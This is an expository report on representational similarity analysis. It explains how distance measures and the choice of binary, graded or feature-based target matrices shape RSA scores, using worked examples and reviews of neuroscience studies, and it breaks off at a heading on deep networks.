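# How the choice of target geometry shapes the results of representational similarity analysis

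## What representational similarity analysis compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a method for describing how a brain region, or a layer of an artificial neural network, arranges a set of stimuli, and for testing hypotheses about that arrangement. A researcher measures the distance between the system's responses to each pair of stimuli, puts the distances in a table, and compares it with a table of the distances that a hypothesis predicts. The method comes from neuroscience, and *The topology of representational geometry* reports more than 3,300 citations for the paper that introduced it. Researchers now also use RSA to study language models, for instance to test whether a model's internal activations place numbers along a continuous scale or group them by number of digits.

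### From stimuli to a score

The researcher first chooses the stimuli (images, words, numbers, sentences), presents each one to the system and records a vector of activity, which is the representation of that stimulus. The vector has one entry per unit, and a unit may be a neuron in a cell recording, a voxel (a small block of tissue) in a brain scan, or a hidden unit in a network. Researchers may have to decide how to get a single vector per stimulus. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) placed each number in four carrier sentences and averaged the activations to get one vector per number at each layer.

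The next step is to compute the distance between the representations of each pair of stimuli. K stimuli form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 stimuli give 120 pairs. The 92 images on which Nili, Wingfield and colleagues modelled their demonstration in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) give 4,186. The distances go into a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with the stimuli in the same order along both edges. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, because the distance between a representation and itself is zero. An RDM computed from the network or brain under study is called the measured RDM.

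The researcher also makes a second table, the target RDM, which lists the distances that a hypothesis predicts for the same pairs. Finally, the researcher correlates the entries on one side of the diagonal in the first table with the matching entries in the second. The diagonal is left out because its zeros would agree under any hypothesis. The correlation coefficient, called the RDM comparator, is usually Pearson's or Spearman's, which is Pearson's computed on ranks. The choice matters most when a target assigns the same value to many pairs.

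Suppose a layer has two units and responds to four words with these activations: mouse (1, 1), horse (1, 5), scooter (4, 1), truck (4, 5). The first unit separates animals from vehicles, and the second separates small things from large ones. One hypothesis is that the layer groups the words by category, and another is that it groups them by size. Each hypothesis gives a target that assigns 0 to pairs of words in the same group and 1 to all other pairs.

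| Pair | Euclidean | Squared Euclidean | Cosine | Category target | Size target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse, horse | 4 | 16 | 0.168 | 0 | 1 |
| scooter, truck | 4 | 16 | 0.205 | 0 | 1 |
| mouse, scooter | 3 | 9 | 0.143 | 1 | 0 |
| horse, truck | 3 | 9 | 0.112 | 1 | 0 |
| mouse, truck | 5 | 25 | 0.006 | 1 | 1 |
| horse, scooter | 5 | 25 | 0.572 | 1 | 1 |

With Euclidean distances and Pearson's correlation, the size target scores 0.87 and the category target scores exactly 0. The category target scores 0 because pairs within a category lie 4 apart, and pairs across categories also lie 4 apart on average. Yet the first unit alone separates animals from vehicles without error. A reader who saw only the score would probably conclude, wrongly, that the layer carries no information about category.

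### Four ways to measure distance

Let x and y be two representations with n units each, let x̄ and ȳ be their means across units, and let ‖x‖ be the length of x. Four distances account for most of what follows:

- Euclidean distance: d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]
- Squared Euclidean distance: d²(x, y) = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²
- Cosine distance: 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)
- Correlation distance: 1 − r(x, y), where r is Pearson's correlation across units. This equals the cosine distance between x − x̄ and y − ȳ.

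Squared Euclidean distance has a property that matters a good deal for building targets: it adds up over orthogonal features. Suppose two stimuli differ in category, which shifts the activations by a vector a, and also in size, which shifts them by a vector b. The squared length of the total shift is

‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2(a · b).

If the two directions are orthogonal, a · b is zero, so the last term is zero too. In the example, mouse and truck differ by 3 in category and 4 in size, so their squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25, as in the table. Unsquared Euclidean distances do not add in this way, since the distance between mouse and truck is 5, not 3 + 4 = 7. The hypothesis that each feature contributes independently along its own orthogonal direction can therefore be expressed as a sum of squared distances, one for each feature.

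If the category and size directions met at 60 degrees instead of 90, the squared distance between mouse and truck would rise to 37 and the one between horse and scooter would fall to 13, although both pairs would still differ on the same two features by the same amounts. A target that adds up feature differences gives both pairs the same value. Using such a target therefore assumes that the directions are at right angles, which its author may not have stated.

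Cosine and correlation distance discard the length of the vectors and keep only their direction. Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019), in *Measures of Neural Similarity*, divide the common measures into those that depend on the angle between two vectors and those that depend on differences in magnitude. In their example with three stimuli and two voxels, stimulus a is more similar to b than to c by Pearson correlation, but more similar to c by Euclidean distance. The measures disagree more drastically on the four invented words. Mouse and truck are one of the two most distant pairs by Euclidean distance but by far the closest pair by cosine distance, because their vectors point in almost the same direction. Switching to cosine distance lowers the size target's score from 0.87 to 0.29, even though the layer and the hypothesis are the same.

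Correlation distance can also mislead when responses are weak. Take two faint patterns over four units, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1). They lie 0.28 apart in Euclidean distance, but their correlation is zero, so their correlation distance is 1. Two strong patterns, (10, −10, 10, −10) and (12, −8, 8, −12), lie 4 apart in Euclidean distance but have a correlation distance of about 0.02. Even if the faint patterns were just noise from two stimuli that barely drive the system, correlation distance would still place them much further apart than the strong pair. This happens because the measure scales every pattern to the same length before comparing them, which amplifies the noise in faint patterns along with any signal.

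Noise inflates estimates of Euclidean distance. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) point out in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* that two noisy measurements of identical representations will still lie some positive distance apart. Cross-validated distances, computed from independent repetitions, remove this bias.

None of these measures is correct in general, and researchers seem to choose between them by habit as often as by argument. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues observe that neuroscientists usually assume Pearson correlation, while people in machine learning tend to use Euclidean distance for image embeddings and cosine for text. The choice of measure is in a sense part of the hypothesis, because "these two stimuli are represented alike" means something different under each one. For example, cosine distance ignores the magnitude of activation vectors, so researchers have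 a reason to use it if they think later layers respond only to direction, and a reason to avoid it if they think magnitude carries information.

### Why compare distances at all

Comparing activation vectors directly would require a mapping from the units of one system to the units of the other, because unit 17 in one network has no particular relation to unit 17 in another, and still less to any neuron in a monkey. Fitting that mapping generally takes a separate set of data. Comparing RDMs avoids the need for a mapping, and Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, call this the "representational dissimilarity trick". Both systems received the same stimuli, so their RDMs have the same rows and columns and can be compared entry by entry, whatever the units are and however many each system has.

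Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models despite the lack of any unit-to-unit correspondence between them. Their first demonstration compared computational models of widely varying complexity with scans of early visual cortex and a region that responds to faces, taken while people looked at objects.

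The underlying idea goes back to 1970, when the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued that internal representations should preserve the relations between things but need not resemble the things themselves. The representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a taste. They called this a second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations. Shimon Edelman developed the idea in the 1990s into a theory of how vision represents shape, and with colleagues applied it to brain scans of people viewing rendered animals and vehicles.

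Distances preserve much of the information in the vectors. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen show that, under simple assumptions about noise, the distances determine how well a decoder with access to every unit could read out any feature of the stimuli. The distances also contain information that a single decoder's accuracy does not. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-scan study in which both V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and the later area V4 carried information about colour. Decoders identified the colours most accurately from V1, but only V4 arranged them in a way that matched how people perceive colour.

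RSA discards information about which units carry which distinctions. Rotating all the representations together about the origin leaves every Euclidean and cosine distance unchanged. For example, rotating the four invented words by about 53 degrees gives mouse (−0.2, 1.4), horse (−3.4, 3.8), scooter (1.6, 3.8) and truck (−1.6, 6.2). The Euclidean and cosine columns of the table above would stay the same, but neither unit alone now separates animals from vehicles. (Correlation distance is a partial exception, because it subtracts the mean across units, which a rotation generally alters.) Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, list what this kind of analysis ignores: which neuron has which function, where the neurons lie, and whether a few neurons carry a feature or the whole population shares it. They note that this can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending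 on the desired level of description. RSA is the wrong tool for a researcher who wants to know whether a network has a dedicated unit for some concept.

### Where a target comes from

Target RDMs come from three kinds of source, which differ in how much the researcher decides.

The researcher may write the target by hand, from a hypothesis. Kriegeskorte and Kievit reproduce a set of such targets from a study of how the brain responds to faces. For the same photographs, one target predicts distances from the direction of the gaze, another from the direction of the head regardless of the eyes, and the last from whether the face looks at the viewer, to the left or to the right. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* uses five handwritten targets for numbers, including the difference between two numbers, the difference between their logarithms, and a 0 or 1 for whether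 they fall in the same category. These targets can disagree sharply. On a logarithmic scale, 9 and 10 are close (0.11 apart, using natural logarithms) and 10 and 99 are far apart (2.29). If the categories are digit counts, 9 and 10 have a distance of 1, the maximum, and 10 and 99 have a distance of 0.

Distances can also come from human judgments. Nili and colleagues mention dissimilarity ratings, how often people confuse two stimuli, and reaction times in tasks where people must tell them apart. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses a public set of judgments from a task in which people arrange several images at once, placing similar ones near each other. Participants' responses determine the individual distances, although the experimenters choose the task and the stimuli.

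The target may also be the RDM of another network. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares the hidden layers of language models with reference geometries that include FastText, an older system that gives each word a fixed vector; the language model BERT; and a consensus computed across models. It uses similarities instead of distances, which only reverses the scale. A high score means that the two systems arrange the words similarly, but identifying what that shared arrangement is still requires a hypothesis.

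From here on, this report focuses mainly on handwritten targets, because the researcher decides every entry in the table. That includes choosing where the category boundaries run, whether all categories are equally far apart, and whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, so two people with the same verbal hypothesis can easily write different tables.

Researchers usually call these tables "model RDMs", and Nili and colleagues use the name for all of them, whether they come from a concept, a computer model or behaviour. The name suits neuroscience, where the model is a proposed explanation of the brain. In work on language models, the thing to explain is itself a model, so "the model RDM" could mean either side of the comparison. "Target RDM" avoids this ambiguity and has some precedent. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* uses "target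 structure" for the structure that researchers look for in neural recordings.

An RSA score depends on both the measured geometry and the target chosen for comparison. The invented layer scored 0 against one reasonable target and 0.87 against another, though its activations were the same. Since changing the target alone can move the score that far, it is unclear what we can learn about the network from the score.

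## Binary, graded and feature-based targets

A target RDM assigns a value to every pair of stimuli, including pairs the researcher never thought about, and the comparator uses all of these values to compute the score. To interpret the score, we therefore need to know every prediction in the RDM, and these often go beyond the hypothesis the researcher had in mind.

### Binary targets

A binary target sorts the stimuli into categories. It gives a pair 0 if both members belong to the same category, and 1 otherwise. Pearson's correlation ignores the scale and the zero point of both tables, so a binary target scores a perfect 1 when the measured distances meet three conditions:

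- all pairs within a category are the same distance apart;
- all pairs from different categories are the same distance apart;
- the between-category distance is larger than the within-category one.

Few researchers intend everything that a binary target implies. Someone who writes one for animals and tools usually means that animals tend to lie closer to other animals than to tools. But the target also makes a cat exactly as far from a lion as from a wasp. It rules out any ordering within a category, because three items at equal distances form an equilateral triangle and cannot lie along a line. With three or more categories, it also places all the categories equally far apart (a simplex geometry), so that cats are no closer to dogs than to trucks.

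The binary target doesn't measure how tight the categories are. If every within-category distance is 1 and every between-category distance is 1.1, the target scores 1, just as it would if each category had collapsed to a single point. It also can't distinguish between most of the arrangements in which a category is easy to read out. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw several hypothetical geometries for light and dark items. In one, each category forms a cluster of distinct items. In another, the dark items have merged while the light ones remain distinct. In a third, the items lie on two parallel lines, with each dark item directly opposite a light one. A straight boundary separates light from dark in all three, but none of them has the two-valued distance table that a binary target predicts. Of the geometries they draw, only the one where each category has merged into a single point has that table.

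Real categories can be lopsided in the same way. *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* compared several targets with responses to 32 images of animals and tools. In all four animal-selective brain regions, the target that correlated best with the responses (0.30 to 0.42) put the animals close together and left the tools as far from one another as from the animals. In the two tool-selective regions, the reverse target, in which only the tools cluster, correlated with the responses at 0.17 to 0.21. The usual category target would hide this difference between regions because it makes both groups equally compact. The one-sided targets still have only two values, so they cannot show which animals lie closer together.

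### Graded targets

A graded target gives each stimulus a position in some structure and predicts distances from those positions. For positions s on a line, the predicted distance between stimuli i and j is |s(i) − s(j)|. On a circle, it is the length of the shorter arc between them. Orientation, for example, repeats every 180 degrees, so an orientation of 157.5 degrees is 45 degrees from one of 22.5 degrees. In a tree, the distance may be the number of branches between two leaves.

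How strong a hypothesis such a table expresses depends partly on the comparator. A rank correlation tests only the order of the distances, such as whether left is further from right than from straight ahead. Pearson's correlation also tests the relative sizes of the gaps between distances, and cosine similarity, which keeps the zero point, tests the ratios of the distances themselves. The target also has to use the same kind of distance as the measured data. Four points evenly spaced on a line have Euclidean distances of 1, 2 and 3, but squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. A target of 1, 2 and 3 would therefore not have a perfect Pearson correlation with the squared distances, even though the hypothesis of an evenly spaced line is correct.

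Sometimes the scientific question is whether a graded or a binary target fits the data better. In the face study that Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, the graded target for gaze direction predicts that a left gaze is further from a right gaze than from a direct one, whereas the binary target, which sorts gazes into left, direct and right, makes all three equally distant from one another. The results suggested that a region in the right temporal lobe might represent gaze direction, whichever way the head was turned.

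Evidence suggests that human ventral temporal cortex arranges objects along a continuum of animacy instead of dividing them into two groups. In *The nature of the animacy organization in human ventral temporal cortex*, Thorat, Proklova and Peelen (2019) tested whether an animal's place on this continuum depends on how many visual features typical of animals it has and how far people perceive it as an agent. Each factor independently explained part of the continuum. A binary target of animate against inanimate could not have detected either effect, because it treats all animals as equally animate.

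A good fit to a graded target does not show which property the representation is graded by. If larger animals in the stimulus set are also more familiar, a target built from size will fit a representation of familiarity quite well. A good fit to a linear arrangement also does not rule out a circular one, unless the stimuli include pairs for which the two predict different distances.

### Feature-based targets

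A feature-based target starts from a list of features and adds up the differences between two stimuli:

t(i, j) = w₁[f₁(i) − f₁(j)]² + w₂[f₂(i) − f₂(j)]² + …

Here f₁(i) is the value of stimulus i on the first feature, and w₁ is the weight of that feature. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* builds its targets from the same kind of squared differences, with one table for each feature or category label. Most of the labels are binary, and for these the squared difference is 1 when only one of the two images has the feature and 0 otherwise.

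To build a feature-based target, researchers must choose a list of features and a weight for each. They can also fit the weights to data, but this raises other problems. The target also assumes that the features are orthogonal, as the earlier example with directions at 60 degrees showed. It does not show whether an unlisted feature would fit the data as well as a listed one.

When a researcher sets all weights to 1, the way the features are coded still determines how much each property counts. Suppose the stimuli are red or blue and come in four shapes. A researcher might code colour as one feature, "is red", and shape as four features, "is a circle", "is a square" and so on. Two items that differ only in colour then differ on one feature, while a circle and a square of the same colour differ on two, "is a circle" and "is a square". Shape therefore gets twice the weight of colour, although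 the researcher may have meant to favour neither.

The three kinds of target overlap. A binary target is a feature-based target whose only feature is category membership, and a target built from several present-or-absent features has graded distances. When reading a study, knowing which pairs of items have equal distances in its target is more useful than knowing whether the target is called binary, graded or feature-based.

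### Eight coloured shapes

Combining two colours, red and blue, with four shapes gives 8 items and 28 pairs. Suppose a network encodes colour along one axis and places the four shapes at equal distances from one another in a space at right angles to that axis. If a difference in colour adds 3 to the squared distance and a difference in shape adds 1, there are only three kinds of pair.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Measured squared distance | Colour target | Shape target | Colour plus shape |
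|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same colour, different shape | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different colour, same shape | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Different colour, different shape | 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Correlating each target with the measured column over all 28 pairs gives these Pearson scores:

| Target | Score |
|---|---|
| Colour only (binary) | 0.97 |
| Colour plus shape, equal weights | 0.88 |
| Colour plus shape, shape counted double | 0.56 |
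| Shape only (binary) | −0.13 |

The network's encoding has no noise, and a decoder could read out every item's colour and shape without error. Yet the colour-only target scores higher than the target that weights colour and shape equally, and the shape target scores below zero.

The score is negative because of how the stimuli pair up. The set contains one item of each combination of shape and colour, so two items with the same shape must differ in colour, and all four such pairs lie 3 apart. Of the 24 pairs that differ in shape, the 12 that share a colour lie 1 apart and the 12 that differ in colour lie 4 apart, for an average of 2.5. Same-shape pairs are therefore further apart on average, because they always differ in colour, while different-shape pairs do so only half the time. A reader who relied on the −0.13 alone would make the same mistake as with the category target for the four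 words, or might even conclude that the network pushes items of the same shape apart.

The result depends on the ratio of the two weights. If colour contributes a and shape contributes b, same-shape pairs lie a apart and different-shape pairs lie b + a/2 apart on average, so the shape target scores below zero whenever a is more than twice b. The colour target overtakes the equal-weight target at the same point, because the two have the same variance over these 28 pairs. Adding shape to the colour target therefore lowers the score whenever shape alone correlates negatively with the data. With a ratio of 1.5 to 1, the equal-weight target would score highest. The network encodes shape in both cases, so which target scores highest is not evidence of whether it encodes shape.

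The target that includes both factors scores lower only because its weights are wrong. It would score 0.99 with weights of 2 for colour and 1 for shape, and exactly 1 with weights of 3 and 1.

One remedy is to regress the measured distances on both targets at once, that is, to look for the constant c and the weights w₁ and w₂ that make c + w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape as close as possible to the measured distance. The three kinds of pair give three equations:

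- c + w₂ = 1
- c + w₁ = 3
- c + w₁ + w₂ = 4

Subtracting the first from the third gives w₁ = 3, and subtracting the second from the third gives w₂ = 1, which leaves c = 0. The regression recovers the true weights because it holds colour fixed when comparing pairs that differ in shape with pairs that don't, whereas the simple correlation mixes the effects of shape and colour.

The perfect fit is no evidence for the model here, because three unknowns can match any three distances. The zero constant is informative, because it is the expected result if the two features add up and nothing else separates the items. With unsquared distances (1, 1.73 and 2), the regression would have fitted just as perfectly, with weights of 1 and 0.27 and a constant of 0.73. The ratio of the weights would be 3.7 instead of 3, and the constant would correspond to nothing in the network. *The representational space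 of observed actions* therefore uses squared Euclidean distance, which adds up linearly, when it regresses brain responses on ten targets at once. These targets include the meaning of an action, the objects involved and the number of people.

Regression is now a common way to handle crossed factors. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* (2025), a methods guide, describes a study of the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word and have to name the hue it is written in. As with the coloured shapes, two trials may share the hue, the word, both or neither. The researchers modelled the distances between trials with three targets at once, including one for whether two trials shared a hue.

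In the eight-item example, the colour and shape targets correlate at only −0.35, which inflates the variance of each fitted weight by a factor of 1.14. A researcher who ran the usual check for collinearity would find no problem, but would still get the shape score badly wrong if they correlated each target separately.

The stimulus set also affects a target's score. Suppose the researcher adds a second copy of each coloured shape, and the network represents the copies identically. The distance between each shape and its copy is 0, which lowers the average distance for same-shape pairs and raises the shape target's score from −0.13 to +0.13, although the network has not changed. Larger crossed designs further weaken the correlation between targets. Grootswagers, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding*, showed people 256 striped patterns that combined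 four levels each of orientation, stripe width, colour and contrast. They wrote a graded target for each feature, based on how many ranks apart two levels were. With that many combinations, any two of the targets correlate at only about −0.007, so a simple correlation for one feature picks up almost nothing from the others.

Small designs are still used, however. *Top-down modulation of visual action perception* (2025) used eight videos, with separate binary targets for the actor's gender, whether the actor used a hand or a foot, and whether the action was aimed at an object or a person. If the videos fully cross these factors, as their number suggests, any two of these targets correlate at −0.17 across the eight videos. The study scanned people watching each video under three tasks, and across all 24 combinations of video and task the correlation weakens to about −0.05.

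### Veridical and categorical targets for orientation

*A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy* (Chunharas, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) compares two targets on real data about how people see and remember tilted lines. The researchers reanalysed brain scans of six people who had performed two tasks. In the viewing task, participants watched a striped pattern for nine seconds and reported brief drops in contrast. In the memory task, they saw a pattern for half a second, held its orientation in mind for 13 seconds and then reproduced it. For each task and visual area, the researchers computed a table of similarities between the responses to all 180 orientations, in one-degree steps.

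They compared these tables with two targets, both derived from a single curve that describes how often each orientation occurs in the natural world. Vertical and horizontal edges are common and oblique ones are rare. The curve can be written as

f(θ) = (1 − |sin 2θ|)² + 0.1,

which peaks at 1.1 for vertical and horizontal and falls to 0.1 at 45 and 135 degrees.

For the "veridical" target, the researchers simulated 180 idealised neurons, each tuned to one orientation. Efficient coding theory holds that the brain devotes more resources to stimuli it encounters often, so they made each neuron's response stronger in proportion to the curve at its preferred orientation. They then correlated the simulated responses to every pair of orientations. In the resulting table, similarity is high between neighbouring orientations and somewhat higher around vertical and horizontal.

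The "categorical" target uses the same curve to measure how different two orientations look. The distance between two orientations is the total rise and fall of the curve between them. The curve is steep near horizontal, so 88 and 92 degrees are about 0.27 apart, but it is almost flat near the diagonal, so 43 and 47 degrees are practically identical. Orientations of 80 and 100 degrees, on either side of horizontal, differ by only 20 degrees but are 1.13 apart, whereas 10 and 80 degrees are 0.87 apart. Vertical and horizontal thus act as boundaries between two categories, left-tilted and right-tilted.

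This target is graded, despite its name. A binary target with the same boundaries would assign a distance of 0 to 10 and 80 degrees, just as it would to 43 and 47. The veridical target also depends on choices that its name does not specify. Chunharas and colleagues point out that its shape follows from their choice to vary the strength of the simulated responses, rather than, say, the width of the tuning, and to compare the responses by correlation. Efficient coding is compatible with other choices.

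Because the two targets overlap, the researchers removed from each the part that the other could predict, then correlated the remainder with the data. (In the example of the coloured shapes, this procedure gives 0.99 for colour and 0.23 for shape, so it too makes shape's negative score positive.) During viewing, the veridical target fitted better in every area except the parietal group IPS1 to IPS3, where the two did not differ reliably. During memory, the categorical target fitted better overall, and its advantage tended to grow from the earliest visual areas onwards. The advantage was significant in V3, V3AB, V4 and the parietal area IPS0. The main pattern held when the researchers correlated each target with the data directly, regressed the data on both targets, or replaced the natural-world curve with one based on the memory errors of 17 other people. With that curve, the advantage in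 IPS0 fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

During viewing, V3AB responded similarly to 45 and 135 degrees, as if it grouped all diagonals together. Neither target predicts this similarity, and the categorical target gives those two orientations the greatest possible distance. The veridical target still fit V3AB better than the categorical target, which was the only alternative tested. One reviewer asked how well a target with symmetrical diagonals would have fit. Another thought the measured table for IPS0 looked less categorical than the categorical target, and more like something in between.

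A supplementary analysis partly answers the second point by letting the exponent in the curve, which is 2 in the formula above, vary freely. An exponent of 2 gives the categorical target, about 0.4 gives a target that closely resembles the veridical one, and about 0.55 gives one that treats all orientations nearly evenly. The best exponent stayed close to 0.55 in every area during viewing, but during memory it rose gradually along the visual hierarchy up to IPS0. I trust this result more than the comparison between two fixed targets because it allows for intermediate geometries and shows where each area falls among them. The exact values remain uncertain because there were six participants and two-thirds of the memory trials included visual distractors.

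### Is a binary target a harmless first pass?

Researchers could reply that nobody takes a binary target literally. They can write one quickly, use it to test whether the category matters at all, and move on to finer targets if it does.

A categorical target is reasonable when the research question is equally coarse. Nili and colleagues simulated responses to 92 images, with clusters for animate and inanimate things and further structure within each cluster. A categorical target with some added detail about the animate things captured the clusters but missed the finer structure. It ranked second, significantly behind the true geometry. A researcher who started with this target would have learned something correct and could then have refined it. However, all but one of the candidate targets were significantly related to the simulated data, so a significant correlation establishes little. The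 simulation also favored categorical targets, because Nili and colleagues had mixed one into the true geometry.

The first pass does harm when researchers stop studying a factor because it scored low. The shape target would have failed any test for a positive correlation, so a researcher who used it to decide whether to study shape further would have dropped a factor that the network encodes perfectly.

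A high score can also mislead, particularly when the stimuli vary continuously. Eight items evenly spaced along a line form no groups, yet a binary target that separates the lower four from the upper four has a Pearson correlation of 0.67 with their Euclidean distances. Moving the boundary to just after the second item still gives 0.50. Any cut through the line produces a positive score, because items on opposite sides tend to be further apart than items on the same side. The score therefore can't show that the network has a category boundary there or anywhere else. To claim a boundary, the researcher has to show that the binary target explains something that the graded one does not.

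Comparing targets is even riskier. The colour target scored higher than a target whose description was closer to the truth, and some correlation coefficients also favour binary targets because of how they treat ties. When a ranking includes a binary target, even one described as a first pass, that target's simplifications affect how the others rank.

Researchers can do better with no more effort by first averaging the measured distances for each kind of pair, before computing any correlation. For the coloured shapes, the averages are 1, 3 and 4, which shows that both factors matter and that colour matters more. For the evenly spaced line, the averages rise steadily with the number of steps between items, with no jump at the supposed boundary.

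## Fitting the weights of a feature-based target

For the eight coloured shapes, a regression with two weights recovered the network's geometry exactly. Photographs of real objects differ in far more than two ways, and researchers rarely know beforehand how much each difference counts. So they often fit the weights to the data, which is called reweighting. Reweighting makes a feature-based target much more flexible and can change which of two rival hypotheses scores higher.

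### One RDM and one weight per feature

The procedure starts with a separate RDM of squared differences for each feature. An algorithm then fits a weighted sum of these RDMs, usually plus a constant, to the measured RDM.

Each weight has a geometric meaning. Multiplying a feature by a number v stretches or squeezes the space along that feature's axis, and the squared differences change by v²:

[v f(i) − v f(j)]² = v² [f(i) − f(j)]²

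The weight w on the feature's RDM is therefore v², which cannot be negative. A negative weight would mean that two stimuli move closer together because they differ on the feature, and scaling a feature cannot do that. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, point out that excluding negative weights loses nothing, since flipping the sign of a feature (v = −1) leaves all distances unchanged. They used non-negative least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights that are zero or above. Ordinary regression can return negative weights when features overlap and the data are noisy.

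The measured RDM should again contain squared Euclidean distances. Correlation distance also works, because it is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between patterns with the same mean and length.

Reweighting also corrects for arbitrary choices in how the features are coded. Coding the coloured shapes with one feature for "is red" and four for the shapes gave shape twice the weight of colour. Fitting the weights to that network's distances gives 3 for "is red" and 0.5 for each of the four shape features. Two different shapes differ on two of those features, so they are 1 apart, as they are in the network.

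### Testing the weights on new stimuli

With a hundred or more weights, the algorithm can fit noise. Suppose one image produces, by chance, a response far from all the others, and is also the only image with a handle. A large weight on "handle" will then let the target match all of that image's distances. The score rises, although the researcher has learned nothing about how the system treats handles.

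The standard safeguard is to fit the weights on some of the stimuli and score them on the rest. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had 96 images, which form 4,560 pairs. They fitted the weights on 88 images (3,828 pairs), predicted the 28 distances among the other eight, and repeated this with new random splits until they had a prediction for every pair. Each split leaves out the 704 pairs that combine a training image with a test image.

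Testing whether the weights generalize to new images requires holding out whole images, although holding out single pairs would be easier. Suppose a mug is the only image with a handle. If only its distance to a banana is held out, the weight on "handle" can still fit whatever is peculiar to the mug from its other distances. This will improve the prediction for the held-out pair but would not help with a new image. When whole images are held out, a feature that belongs to a single image cannot improve any prediction. If that image is in the training set, the test images don't differ on the feature, and if it is in the test set, the training images contain no information about the weight.

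Fitting even a modest number of weights can make a target match brain data less well. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte combined 27 older vision models with equal weights, and the combination scored 0.17 against human brain data on Kendall's tau-a, a rank correlation. They then fitted 31 weights: one for each model, one for the equal-weight combination itself, and three for classifiers trained to detect animals, faces and bodies. On held-out images the score fell to 0.13, even though setting the other 30 weights to zero would have reproduced the equal-weight combination.

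### Stretching is not shearing

Using one weight per feature can stretch the space along the listed features, but it cannot change the angles between them. When the category and size directions of the four invented words met at 60 degrees, the squared distance was 37 between mouse and truck but 13 between horse and scooter. No choice of weights can reproduce that difference, and the closest fit from a weighted sum is 25 for both pairs.

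A full linear map from features to units can also shear the space, which adds a cross-term to the squared distance:

w₁Δ₁² + w₂Δ₂² + 2mΔ₁Δ₂

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences on the two features, and m measures how much their directions overlap. If animals are coded as 0 and vehicles as 1, and small things as 0 and large ones as 1, then going from mouse to truck changes both features by +1, while going from horse to scooter changes category by +1 and size by −1. With weights of 9 and 16 and m = 6, the cross-term adds 12 for the first pair and subtracts 12 for the second, giving totals of 37 and 13.

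This flexibility requires 37,920 weights to map 120 features to 316 voxels. The distances alone depend on 7,260 weights and pairwise overlaps, more than the 4,560 distances that 96 images provide. A researcher who wants the full map therefore needs more stimuli or extra assumptions, such as a penalty on large weights, and these assumptions influence the result.

### Categories or visual features?

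*Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* applied reweighting to the long-running question of what inferior temporal cortex (IT) represents. IT is a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. Some findings suggest that it represents an object's category, and others its parts, shapes, colours and textures. The researchers, Kamila Jozwik, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Marieke Mur, used 96 colour images of faces, animals, fruit, natural scenes and manmade objects.

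The researchers asked fifteen people to describe the images, giving at least five categories and five visible features for each. They kept descriptions that at least three people had used. Fourteen other people then ticked the descriptions that applied to each image. Eight people judged each list, and a description counted as present if at least six of them had ticked it. After merging descriptions that nearly always occurred together, the researchers had 114 category dimensions, such as "face", "mammal" and "animal", and 120 feature dimensions, such as "eye", "handle", "circular" and "green".

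They wanted to explain two sets of data: brain scans of four people, and similarity judgments from 16 people who each spent an hour arranging the images on a screen. For both, they compared six targets (categories, features, and the two combined, each with equal and with fitted weights). They fitted the weights on 88 images and tested on eight, as above, and scored every target with Kendall's tau-a. The noise ceiling in the table estimates the score that the true geometry would reach, given the noise in the data.

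| | IT | Similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted categories against fitted features | No significant difference | Categories higher |
| Fitted combination against fitted categories | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Equal-weight features | Below fitted categories and both combinations | Lowest of the six |
| Distance from the noise ceiling | All six fell short | Fitted categories and fitted combination came close |

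None of the targets was significantly related to responses in early visual cortex, which the researchers included as a control. This makes it less likely that the targets would fit just any visual response.

The category target explains the judgments better than the feature target does, but the two explain IT about equally well. The weighting may also affect the comparison, though the evidence for this is weaker. A researcher who compared the fitted category target with an equal-weight feature target would have concluded that categories explain IT better. However, in IT, fitting did not significantly raise the feature target's score, and the two equal-weight targets did not differ significantly. For the judgments, fitting improved every target, but categories ranked above features with or without it.

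The feature and category targets performed equally well, and combining them did no better than using either alone. The researchers concluded that both targets succeed because of what they share, and that IT emphasises visual features that help to tell categories apart. For example, if every animal in a set has a visible head and no other object does, "head" and "animal" have identical RDMs, and a feature target can match the category target by weighting that feature. But the combined target has 234 weights, and overfitting may cancel some of what it gains from the extra information. The absence of a gain is therefore only weak evidence that features unrelated to categories play no part in IT.

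Overlap also makes the individual weights hard to interpret. When two features occur in nearly the same images, the algorithm can give most of the weight to either one with little effect on the fit. The researchers note this problem, and also that many dimensions applied to only one image, and they treat their ranking of individual features as exploratory. Features such as "head", "skin" and "hair" were prominent for IT, but this doesn't establish that IT represents skin rather than something that occurs with it.

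### Adding deep networks

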